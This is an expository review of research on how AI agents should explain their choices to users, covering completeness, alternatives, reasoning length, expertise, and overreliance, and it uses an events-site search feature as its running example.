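An agent can explain more in several ways. When adding search to the events site, it could write ten paragraphs of reasoning about the nightly update instead of one, list nine alternatives instead of two, go into more detail, down to the line of code that schedules the job, or report the choice earlier, while it is still working. Researchers have mostly varied one of these at a time and found different effects, so "explain more" and "explain less" are too vague to be useful advice.

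### Two early experiments

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished an explanation's soundness from its completeness. Soundness is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system it covers ("the whole truth"). Suppose the agent weighed speed, upkeep and popularity before choosing Elasticsearch. If it tells the owner that only speed mattered, its explanation is unsound. An accurate explanation of that choice that leaves out the nightly update is sound but incomplete.

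Seventeen people without a computing background listened to songs picked by a recommendation program and read explanations on paper. The program combined 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The least accurate explanation replaced all 100 trees with a single test on one feature. The less complete explanations left out information such as an overview of how the program worked. After each song, a researcher asked the listener why the program had recommended it.

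In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, three of the four best scores for understanding came from people with the soundest and most complete explanations. The researchers had expected medium soundness and completeness to work best, but most people in that group scored near the bottom. Explanations that were sound but incomplete worked badly, apparently because people focused on complicated sheets about individual songs and neglected the rest. The three lowest trust ratings came from people with the least sound explanations. Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. The participants were also learning how a program worked, which probably takes more explanation than deciding whether to keep a search feature.

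In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) asked 65 people to compare two styles of reasons for moves in the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. A "focused" reason for moving left was that the frog could then jump onto the next log. The "complete" reason also covered which logs would arrive too late and what the frog might do next. Forty-eight people had more confidence in an agent that gave complete reasons, and 15 preferred focused ones. The split was similar when participants imagined a robot that had just made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Some who preferred focused reasons found it easier to look for a fault one step at a time.

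These results are evidence only of what people preferred, because human players had made the moves and a separate program wrote the reasons afterwards. People therefore gained confidence in the agent's ability from text that could not have described how anyone chose the moves.

### One analysis or several

The story of the teacher and the aquarium tickets comes from *Agentic Path Maps*, which also contains the most direct test of whether seeing alternatives changes what people conclude. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 48 novice analysts, who knew some statistics but not enough to plan a multiverse analysis themselves. Each participant considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses of the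 same data, with results ranging from negative to positive.

Participants first marked the relationship they thought most likely and the range they considered plausible. They then studied results that the researchers described as AI-generated, and marked their beliefs again with the results hidden. For one question they saw a single analysis, which was always the lowest or highest of the nine. For the other they saw several side by side, along with the choices behind each. Half the participants saw all nine, and half saw only the lowest, median and highest.

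To measure how far a result pulled people's beliefs, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Suppose someone believes that having children lowers the rate of affairs by 2 percentage points, and then sees an analysis in which it raises the rate by 6 points. If they end up believing that it raises the rate by 4 points, they have moved 6 of the 8 points towards the result, so the weight of advice is 6 / 8 = 0.75. Ignoring the result gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1. A high weight counts as overreliance here because the result was an extreme one among nine equally defensible results.

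The table gives the effects in standardised units, so that measures on different scales can be compared, with the range of uncertainty in brackets.

| Measure | Several analyses instead of one | Nine analyses instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) | −0.20 (−0.74 to 0.34) |
| Distance of final belief from the median result | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) | −0.24 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
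| Width of the range people considered plausible | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) | 0.03 (−0.40 to 0.44) |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) | 0.18 (−0.42 to 0.74) |
| Mental load from the material | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 0.22 (−0.36 to 0.78) |
| Mental load from the presentation | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) | 0.08 (−0.47 to 0.68) |
| Mental effort that helps learning | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) | −0.14 (−0.75 to 0.43) |

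People who saw several analyses relied much less on an extreme result, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the valid ones. The weight of advice fell by 0.28 in the original units, so the person in the example, with 8 points to move, would have moved about 2.2 points less (0.28 × 8). People who saw several analyses also spent about 138 more seconds reviewing and had a higher mental load.

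The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The single analysis was always an extreme one, and an agent that ran one of the nine at random would usually produce something less misleading. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also removed some very high and very low weights, which they had not planned when they registered the study. After seeing valid analyses that pointed in opposite directions, people moved towards the middle but barely widened the range they considered plausible.

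The participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific statistical model or control variable. Another ten wanted to change the model or the controls but didn't name a replacement. One of them would have tried other approaches but was "not sure what exactly those would entail". The participants had some training in statistics, so the owner of the events site is unlikely to think of updating the index on every change without help.

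It is much less clear how many alternatives to show. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues see diminishing returns beyond three and consider a small sample a promising compromise. They may be right, but every interval in the right-hand column includes zero. With 24 people in each group, the results don't establish whether nine analyses are better than three, worse, or about the same.

The three analyses were also an unusually good sample because they covered both ends of the range and the middle. The researchers could choose them only because they already had all nine results. An agent that picked three at random might show three that nearly agreed, and its user would wrongly conclude that the choice of method hardly mattered.

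### Brief and extensive reasoning

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) instead varied the length of the reasoning. They had 752 people play hiring managers and decide whether to hire candidates from ratings of their education and experience. Participants could learn from ten past hiring decisions. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

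After 20 candidates, participants also received a third rating, for how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. It mattered more than either of the others in the formula that determined the right answers. Chen, Gao and Liang had set up the task so that the AI was more accurate than people without the third rating and less accurate than people with it.

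One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw extensive reasoning, in which the AI reached its recommendation by three separate routes. The third saw a brief version with only one of these routes.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the third rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the third rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
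| Gain in accuracy from having the third rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning, even though they knew the AI lacked an important fact. They also gained less from knowing that fact themselves. Compared with seeing no reasoning, the gain was about a ninth smaller with brief reasoning and about a sixth smaller with extensive reasoning.

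"Crowds out" is a strong term for this, because people still used most of what they knew. Part of the difference may come from the first 20 candidates, where the reasoning made people slightly more accurate because it led them to follow an AI that was better than they were. That left less room for improvement later. But the higher agreement with the AI in the second half is hard to dismiss, since by then people had better information than the AI.

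This kind of loss matters most when the right choice depends on the user's circumstances. Someone who asks an AI to solve an equation seldom knows anything relevant that the AI doesn't, so trusting a good AI a little more does them little harm. On the events site, the owner knows that organisers often cancel on the day, and this knowledge has the same role as the personality rating. If a well-argued case for nightly updates makes the owner less inclined to use that knowledge, the explanation has weakened the contribution the owner was best placed to make.

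The owner is arguably in a worse position than the participants, who knew exactly which fact the AI lacked and had practised using it. Nobody tells the owner that cancellations are relevant. But the hiring task had a simple formula, and experienced managers might rely more on their own knowledge. Chen, Gao and Liang suggest testing an AI that asks what the user knows before it finalises a recommendation.

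Agreement was almost the same with the brief version as with the extensive one, so an agent can't avoid persuading people merely by cutting three paragraphs of reasoning to one.

Showing people very long reasoning may make them less accurate and more overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, with help from an AI that was right on five of them. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw summaries of its reasoning, and a third saw the full traces. The researchers had predicted that both kinds of reasoning would improve scores, but people with summaries did about as well as people with answers alone, and people with full traces did worse. Every group overestimated its performance, and the group with full traces did so most.

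The full traces may have done worse for reasons other than their length. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries for the other groups, but it doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the traces came from a different model. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer, and some may not have done so. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because both came from GPT-5. Its result conflicts with that of Cohen and colleagues, whose written explanations greatly improved people's scores on LSAT questions. Perhaps an explanation written to justify an answer is easier to check than a summary of how a model reached it, but no one has tested this.

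A smaller experiment had the opposite result for full traces. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people judged whether an AI had answered science and mathematics problems correctly. They were right 60.4% of the time with the full trace, 56.2% with a summary and 53.8% with the answer alone. Half of the AI's answers were correct, and the published figures show that the improvement came from those. People with the full trace accepted 76% of the correct answers, compared with 61% for people who saw only the answer, but they rejected about 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 47%. The trace made people more likely to agree with the AI but did not help them spot its mistakes. People shown arguments for and against the answer rejected about 53% of the wrong answers. The groups were small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

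People agree that raw traces are unpleasant to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long traces were repetitive and lacked a summary. Some checked the initial plan and others the key assumptions, so one shortened version is unlikely to suit every reader. But the version people like best may not be the one that helps them find errors, as Lim and colleagues found with their six formats.

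### The level of detail people choose

*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much detail people give when they explain a choice to someone else. The researchers gave 20 people four planning problems, each with a good plan, then added a restriction that made the plan worse or impossible and asked participants to explain why. In one problem, a driver had to deliver meat before it spoiled, and participants had to explain why using a large, unrefrigerated truck made the job impossible.

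A good answer is that the truck is too heavy for the bridge, and the meat will spoil on the longer route. This leaves out loading times, the other delivery and almost everything else in the plan. Krarup and colleagues call such a simplification an abstraction. To test whether it explains why the restricted plan is worse than the original, they remove a condition, such as the time limit on the meat, and work out whether the restricted plan becomes as good.

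The same test works for the events site. The agent prefers updating the index nightly to updating it on every change because the nightly update breaks less often. If both were equally reliable, the agent would have no reason to accept out-of-date results. The agent should therefore mention reliability, and it can leave out the scheduling command, the format of the index and the name of the script.

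The 20 participants wrote 160 explanations, mostly a couple of sentences long and ranging from seven to 88 words. Of these, 151 (94%) relied on at least one abstraction that the researchers could identify. Seventy-one of the 151 used exactly one, and 144 used three or fewer. About three-quarters of all the explanations gave a cause, and the rest only described how the two plans differed, for example by pointing out that one had more steps.

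Short explanations can still be wrong. Of the 265 abstractions that Krarup and colleagues found, 48 had nothing to do with the difference. In a satellite problem, several people blamed the delay on the time needed to switch on a second instrument, although the satellite could switch it on while doing something else. The study also examined what people write, which may differ from what they need to read. Even so, it supports explaining a choice by one to three conditions that made the difference. An agent can check those conditions by asking whether its choice would change without them.

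### Decisions shown while the agent works

In the Agentic Path Maps experiment, people saw alternatives after the work was finished. Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar, their side chat, which points out decisions while the agent is still working. Some of its short notes describe choices the agent made that the user had not specified, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. Others suggest directions to explore, such as tracking guests' allergies. Users can open a note to see the evidence, ask about it, or draft an instruction for the agent, and they can ignore the notes without closing them.

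Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without it, spending about 15 minutes on each task. Half of them made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. The instructions were deliberately vague, and a typical wait for the agent lasted a little over a minute.

Several participants discovered gaps in their own instructions. One said the notes revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". Six noticed an unwanted decision before the agent had finished. Another participant, building a game, saw from the notes what kind of game the agent was making and changed its direction. Without Sidecar, the same participant didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

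In Pu and colleagues' study of Sidecar, the median rating for considering alternatives that people would not have thought of alone rose from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Participants also felt more involved, and spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs instead of 35%. But the median rating for noticing choices they hadn't requested rose only from 5 to 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.242). The evidence that Sidecar reveals hidden decisions therefore comes mainly from interviews.

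Median mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Some of this was welcome because people were thinking about their task instead of shopping or reading messages. But they also had to work out how each note related to what the agent was doing, which was harder when the note was about something too far ahead. One participant found "thinking one step ahead" comfortable, but felt caught in a loop when the next suggestion seemed about to arrive while they were still following up the last one. Another said it was like having to settle minor details and major questions at once.

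The level of detail also mattered. A designer saw notes about gaps in an algorithm, which she had meant to leave to the agent. She would rather have known where it got the spacing and the font.

Pu and colleagues did not measure whether the finished videos and tools were better, and participants' ratings of their own success hardly changed. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of showing decisions from that of the chat or the suggestions. Five participants said they were interested partly because the tool was new, and that interest might fade after a few weeks of use.

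### What to show first

These results suggest what the agent might write when it finishes the search feature:

> Search updates overnight, so an event cancelled at noon stays in the results until the next morning. I assumed that organisers rarely cancel on the day. Search could instead update after every change, but that setup is more likely to break. It could also run inside the site's own database, which would keep it current but might be slower.

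The decision to mention alternatives at all is the best-tested part of this. Seeing several results reduced people's reliance on one extreme result, and people seldom thought of specific alternatives without help. Extending these findings to search features is an inference. The analysts could compare nine numbers on one scale, but the owner has to compare freshness, reliability and speed.

The choice to show two alternatives is also an inference. The experiment supports showing several analyses instead of one, but it doesn't establish whether three are as good as nine. A short list has some support, because it takes less time to read and most of the 20 people who explained plans needed only a few conditions. The variety of the options probably matters more than their number. The owner would learn almost nothing from a list of Elasticsearch and two similar search engines, because all three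 would need a second copy of the data. The options in the message differ in their results for visitors or in how much upkeep they need. They also include a different database, which a list of update schedules would have left out.

No experiment here compared different ways of ordering decisions, so the reason for starting with the nightly update rather than the library also has to be inferred. A decision seems to belong near the top if another option would noticeably change the result, if the better option depends on something the user knows, and if a mistake would be hard to correct later. The nightly update meets all three conditions. The ranking rule comes next because the owner may know whether visitors care more about the date or the closest match, but the rule is easy to change. The library affects upkeep, but few owners know anything that would help the agent choose one.

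The message states an assumption and a consequence but doesn't argue for the nightly update, because in the hiring experiment even brief reasoning made people agree with an AI that lacked an important fact. Naming the assumption should have a different effect, since it tells the owner which fact to check. That is plausible but untested, and a confident statement about what organisers do might persuade some owners too.

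A shortened explanation should leave things out, not replace a complicated reason with a simple false one. Kulesza and colleagues instead suggest giving up some soundness before completeness if people find a full explanation too much work. That may be reasonable for a music program, where a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes. But an owner who believes speed was the agent's only reason for choosing Elasticsearch may give the agent the wrong instruction for the next project.

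Notes about choices that are hard to reverse can't wait until the end, for the same reason that questions about them can't. The Sidecar participants' comments support keeping such notes to the current step and sending them one at a time. But Pu and colleagues compared using Sidecar with getting no notes. None of these studies compared people who saw a decision during the work with people who saw the same decision afterwards.

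Everything else can be available on request, including the full reasoning, the other alternatives, the code and the trace. Five of the people who saw analyses in the Agentic Path Maps experiment asked for a simpler overview that they could expand for details. Another wanted the AI to mark its recommended option but keep the others visible "in case I disagree with it". Kulesza and colleagues proposed something similar in 2013, but with the layers in the opposite order. People would start with the explanation of a particular song and could then open the general account of how the program worked.

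None of these studies compared such a layered display with one that showed everything at once, and some evidence suggests that people won't open the lower layers. Sidecar's users opened 40% of its notes. In the music study, participants seldom referred to the general account, although half of those who did described the process correctly. The agent should therefore assume that many owners will read only the first few sentences. If a choice could send someone to a cancelled concert, those sentences have to mention that choice, even when a fuller explanation is one click away.

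## How the need for explanation changes with expertise

The suggested message about the nightly update suits a site owner, but it leaves out the library, which a developer might look for first. People can be experienced in at least three ways, and each changes what they need from an explanation, so it is too simple to call the developer an expert and the owner a novice.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject. The events site involves two subjects, search technology and local events, and the owner may know as much about local events as the developer knows about search. Knowledge of AI means understanding how models work and where they go wrong. Practice is experience with a particular tool, such as having used Claude Code several hundred times. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, a machine-learning researcher may never have opened Claude Code, and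 someone who uses it daily may know nothing about search engines.

The last column of this table is the least certain, because the best evidence on how often people look covers only practice with a tool.

| Kind of expertise | Questions people ask | Whether they can use the answer | How often they look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Why not the other option I know of? Does it handle this exception? | They can compare the choice with alternatives, or with facts about its purpose | Unclear, but they have more to check each time because they hand over more work |
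| Knowledge of AI | What produced this, and how could I fix it? | They can read technical output such as scores, but may read too much into it | Unclear |
| Practice with a tool | Is it going the way I expect? | They know where to find a detail and how to step in | They approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often |

### Practice with a tool

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's habits differ with experience of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working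 until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

These two trends are compatible. New users who approve each command individually can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. More automatic approval therefore doesn't have to mean less supervision, though the supervision may still be poor. Experienced users didn't interrupt about 91% of turns, and the figures don't show whether they were watching and satisfied or not paying attention.

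The figures are even weaker evidence of how much explanation people need. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions. In 32% of cases, users wanted to add missing technical context or correct something. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to continue alone. Users can correct an agent without having read its reasons, and they don't interrupt over a choice they haven't noticed. For example, if the teacher had used such an agent to buy the aquarium tickets, the purchase would have counted as a turn without an interruption.

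The data are consistent with experienced users needing less explanation because they have learned the agent's habits, or more because they give it harder work. Some of the trend may also be unrelated to learning to supervise. Claude Code asked for permission by default at the time, and some people probably took a while to change the setting. People who disliked the tool may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

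That default has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 an automated check would review the agent's actions in new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic used these figures to argue for the change, and most of the requests were probably for harmless commands that deserved approval. Still, the difference suggests that many people will object to an agent's approach when they see it as a whole, in words, before the work starts. Anthropic doesn't report separate plan rejection rates for new and experienced users.

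### Knowledge of the subject

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined domain expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user.

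The ratings measured people's expertise in the task rather than in their job. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python counted as an expert after specifying exactly which rules a Python script had to enforce and catching a case it handled wrongly. The researcher in Suh and colleagues' interviews who recognised a suspicious result had a similar advantage.

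Claude also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, which commands to run and which programming language to use.

Users can make most of the planning decisions and still leave the agent with choices that matter to them. The owner of the events site decided to add search, which is clearly planning. The choice of a nightly update would probably count as execution, but it determines whether visitors see cancelled concerts. Claude may have missed some decisions that neither side mentioned in the transcript.

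People with more domain expertise got more work from each instruction. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for a typical expert prompt. If experts want to review all the output, they have about five times as much to read per prompt.

They also succeeded more often:

| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
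| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's own confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, the same subject and a similar estimated value, so experts did not do better merely because they chose easier kinds of task. A background in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else.

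The weakness is that Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. If a session went badly for some unrelated reason, Claude might have corrected the user more often, which would have lowered the user's expertise rating too. The signs of success also show whether the work met the request more than whether it was good. The events site, for example, would pass its tests with a nightly update, and an owner who hadn't thought about cancellations would confirm that search worked.

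The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that people who know the subject can direct an agent better. It didn't examine what they read or whether an explanation helped them, so they might need fewer explanations or make better use of the ones they get.

### Tutors and lay people with the same explanations

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same AI explanations to 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 lay people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" isn't enough. After a short training module on effective praise, everyone judged 20 responses without help and 20 in each of four conditions with AI help, which showed the AI's verdict alone, with written reasons, with highlighted passages, or with both. The AI was right 80% of the time.

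Overall, 74.7% of the lay people's judgements were correct, compared with 71.2% of the tutors'. Either group could have scored 80% by accepting every AI verdict.

Tutors accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than lay people did. Chen and colleagues report overreliance of 66% for tutors and 74% for lay people, but these averages include the condition without an AI. In the four conditions with AI help, tutors accepted about 70% of the wrong verdicts and lay people about 80%. These cases were hard, and both groups got more than half of them wrong even without help. But on balance, the tutors' caution made them less accurate. The averages imply that when the AI was right, tutors judged about 82% of responses correctly, compared with about 89% for lay people.

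Written reasons seem to have made the tutors less cautious. The tutors accepted 66% of the wrong verdicts when they saw only the verdict and 75% when they also saw reasons. For lay people, the figures were 76% and 80%. Across both groups, written reasons clearly increased overreliance, and neither reasons nor highlights clearly improved accuracy. Tutors also spent about ten seconds on each response with reasons and six on each without.

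Without help, the tutors scored 69.6% and the lay people 71.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tutors' experience had not made them better at this particular task, so the results don't show that experts make worse use of AI. The tutors may have been more confident than the lay people without being more skilled. A comparison with people who were better at the task could turn out differently. But a job title is evidently a poor guide to who needs an explanation or will use it well.

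### Knowledge of AI

People who understand AI might be expected to see through a bad explanation. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed the same explanations to 96 students taking a university AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet while robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. They watched three robots make identical moves, and the robots differed only in how they explained them:

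- One gave reasons in plain English, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One stated the action, for example "I will stand still."
- One displayed a list of numbers without labels.

The numbers were the program's estimates of how much future reward each move would bring, and the program had the robot make the move with the highest estimate. But they didn't show why one move was better than another, and nobody told the participants what the numbers meant.

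Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were. On all five, the students preferred the robot that gave reasons. Participants without an AI background clearly preferred it to the robot that stated its actions on only one quality, friendliness. Several of them liked plain statements because they could confirm that the robot was doing what it said. The students were more interested in information they might use to repair the robot.

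Both groups trusted the numbers too much. The students found the robot that gave numbers harder to understand than the one that stated its actions, yet they considered it more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign of mathematical reasoning and thought the numbers could help them find faults. A few worked out roughly what the numbers meant, but most of those who praised them did not. People without an AI background ranked the numbers well below plain statements on the other four qualities but showed no clear preference on intelligence. One participant couldn't understand the output and "deemed it to be intelligent" for that reason.

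The popular reasons also deserved some suspicion. Neither group could have known that a separate language program wrote them, or that all three robots chose their moves from the same numbers.

Ehsan and colleagues collected rankings rather than decisions, and the students were still learning about AI. Experienced engineers might have refused to guess what the numbers meant. Even so, knowledge of AI seems to do more to change people's reasons for trusting an explanation than to prevent misplaced trust. This matters for displays such as the Filtered Decision Log, which puts a relevance score beside each source. An engineer may assume that a score of 0.74 is useful for finding faults, while an owner may simply be impressed that the agent calculated it.

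### When guidance gets in the way

Researchers who study teaching have long known about the expertise reversal effect, in which strong guidance that helps beginners can stop helping learners who know more, and may even do harm. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that this guidance can keep beginners from overloading their working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once.

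An explanation of the events site could have this effect. Defining an index as a lookup table from words to entries helps an owner who has never heard of one. A developer already knows this but still has to read the sentence in case it contains something unusual about this index. After a page of such sentences, the developer may miss the one about the nightly update.

Extra support may also affect motivation. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* suggests that it makes a novice feel more competent, whereas an expert may feel less in control. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod gathered 60 studies of the expertise reversal effect, with 176 estimates of the effect and almost 6,000 participants.

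But teaching research is mostly about what people learn, and an owner who approves a search feature isn't necessarily trying to learn anything. The experiment with tutors allows a rough check of whether AI explanations show the same reversal. Compared with seeing only the AI's verdict, seeing both reasons and highlights raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points in each group, from 70.3% to 72.9% for tutors and from 74.2% to 76.8% for lay people. Either gain could be due to chance. The results show no sign of a reversal, but the experiment had little chance of detecting one because the tutors were hardly experts at this task and the explanations were short.

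### Simple steps for novices and dense conclusions for experts

Designers often turn the expertise reversal effect into a rule that novices should get simple explanations and experts dense ones. Two systems from 2026 apply this rule automatically.

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a system that estimates a person's expertise from the wording of each question and their typing rhythm. Experts tend to type technical terms faster and more evenly. The system then prompts a chatbot to give novices simple, concrete explanations and experts dense, rigorous ones. Forty university students asked 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise on each question. Their satisfaction averaged 3.71 out of 5 with ordinary answers and 4.36 with answers adapted to their own expertise ratings.

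Sixteen of the students later rated new answers to 522 of their questions:

| Self-rated expertise | Questions | Ordinary answer | Adapted to self-rating | Adapted to the system's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

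The rule appears to help most at the two ends of the scale and makes almost no difference for people who rated themselves intermediate. The figure for experts is based on only 25 questions. More importantly, Park and colleagues didn't deliberately test answers written for the wrong level. Some answers missed the student's level because the system misjudged it, but in the first study its estimates were off by an average of only 0.4 levels. The extra instructions may simply have produced better answers, in which case novices might have liked the expert version just as much. Satisfaction with an answer is also weak evidence that people can judge the AI's choice of approach.

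Students' self-ratings also varied widely from one question to the next, even within a subject. The owner of the events site is similarly an expert when the agent asks about cancellations and a novice when it mentions indexes, so a single "novice" or "expert" setting would be wrong for part of the conversation.

In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) have the chatbot ask about the user's knowledge first. This might be necessary because GPT-4o often gave inconsistent answers when it had to infer a person's expertise from the same question five times, and on one set of questions it replied "unknown" 83% of the time. Technical terms are a poor clue because anyone can copy them from a website, and some requests, such as "Add search to our site," contain no clues.

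Cao and Huang's system asked an average of 1.2 rounds of questions and correctly identified which of five levels of expertise a person had in 56% to 77% of conversations with people, depending on the model and the set of questions. The best rival method was right in 16% to 20%, which is no better than guessing. They then apply a strict version of the rule, in which novices need short answers free of jargon and experts want the conclusion first, with no background. They state this as a requirement and didn't test it against any other rule.

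The human evaluation couldn't have tested it well anyway. Ten graduate students in computer science and AI acted out all five levels of expertise, using a guide to what each level should know. They rated the adapted answers as easier to understand, but they still had their own technical knowledge when they played novices, such as what an index is.

The rule also fails to separate an explanation's vocabulary from its content. It makes sense to define terms only for the owner, but much less sense to give the developer only a conclusion, because the developer is best able to use the rejected options and the evidence about their speed. An owner doesn't necessarily want less content either. In Kulesza and colleagues' small study, some of the people who best understood the music program had received the fullest explanations, although none had a computing background. An agent could tell both readers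 that search updates overnight but could instead update after every change. It could then tell the owner what happens to a cancelled concert, and tell the developer how the update job recovers from a failure.

### The people who gain least from a trace

People who know little about search have the most to learn from an explanation of the agent's choices, because they can't supply the missing alternatives themselves or recognise a false claim about how indexes work. But a trace is useful mainly to people who already have this knowledge. Pu and colleagues interviewed a user without a technical background who fell back on trusting the agent, and most of the novice analysts in the Agentic Path Maps experiment couldn't name another method to try.

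*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* starts from a similar difficulty. People who can solve a problem themselves don't need the AI's explanation, and people who know nothing about the subject can't follow it. The researchers therefore recruited high school graduates to judge answers to science and mathematics problems from competitive exams. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to verify the answer. As described earlier, a full trace led them to accept more right answers but didn't help them spot wrong ones.

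Explanations may weaken people's ability to judge when an AI is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the incorrect ones. Explanations made people follow the AI more, but their reliance on incorrect predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones, and their accuracy didn't improve on average.

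Three remedies seem possible: teach the user, describe the consequences in plain terms, or bring in a second expert.

Anthropic's study of domain expertise provides some indirect support for teaching. Most of the difference in success was between novices and intermediates, with experts doing only slightly better. If the same holds for judging an agent's choices, a site owner might need only a working knowledge of search. However, Anthropic compared different people rather than teaching anyone, so the intermediates may have had other advantages. A short lesson may not help much. In the tutoring experiment, everyone took the module on effective praise, but lay people still accepted about four-fifths of the AI's wrong verdicts. The module may have helped somewhat, since there was no untrained group for comparison.

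Teaching also takes time that the owner hoped to save by using an agent. It is more worthwhile for someone who will face the same choice every month than for someone who needs one search box.

Describing consequences in plain terms lets people use what they already know. The owner can judge "cancelled events stay in search until the next morning" without knowing how search indexes work. No experiment discussed here tests such statements on people who can't judge the underlying technology, but one shows that a different kind of explanation can help people who would otherwise be guessing.

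In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Without help, they were right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers used people's actual decisions to build a simulated reader, which they used to train a model to write explanations. People who read these explanations were right 63.8% of the time overall and 60.8% of the time on AI-written texts. Five other kinds of explanation improved accuracy on texts written by people but left it at 50% or below on AI-written texts.

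The improvement is modest, and the task had a right answer. Explanations trained with a reader simulated from an AI's decisions helped people much less. An AI playing the reader was right 76.4% of the time with the untrained explanations, probably because it could already recognise AI-written text. Cao and Huang's graduate students had the same problem when they played novices. An agent therefore can't rely on another AI playing the owner to check whether the owner will understand its note about cancelled concerts.

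Explaining a choice's consequences in plain terms also helps only if the user has relevant knowledge. The agent could tell the owner that the library will need occasional security fixes, but the owner may not know whether that means ten minutes a year or a weekend a month, or whether the library's maintainers are reliable. A second expert could help by explaining the choice to the owner or judging it for them.

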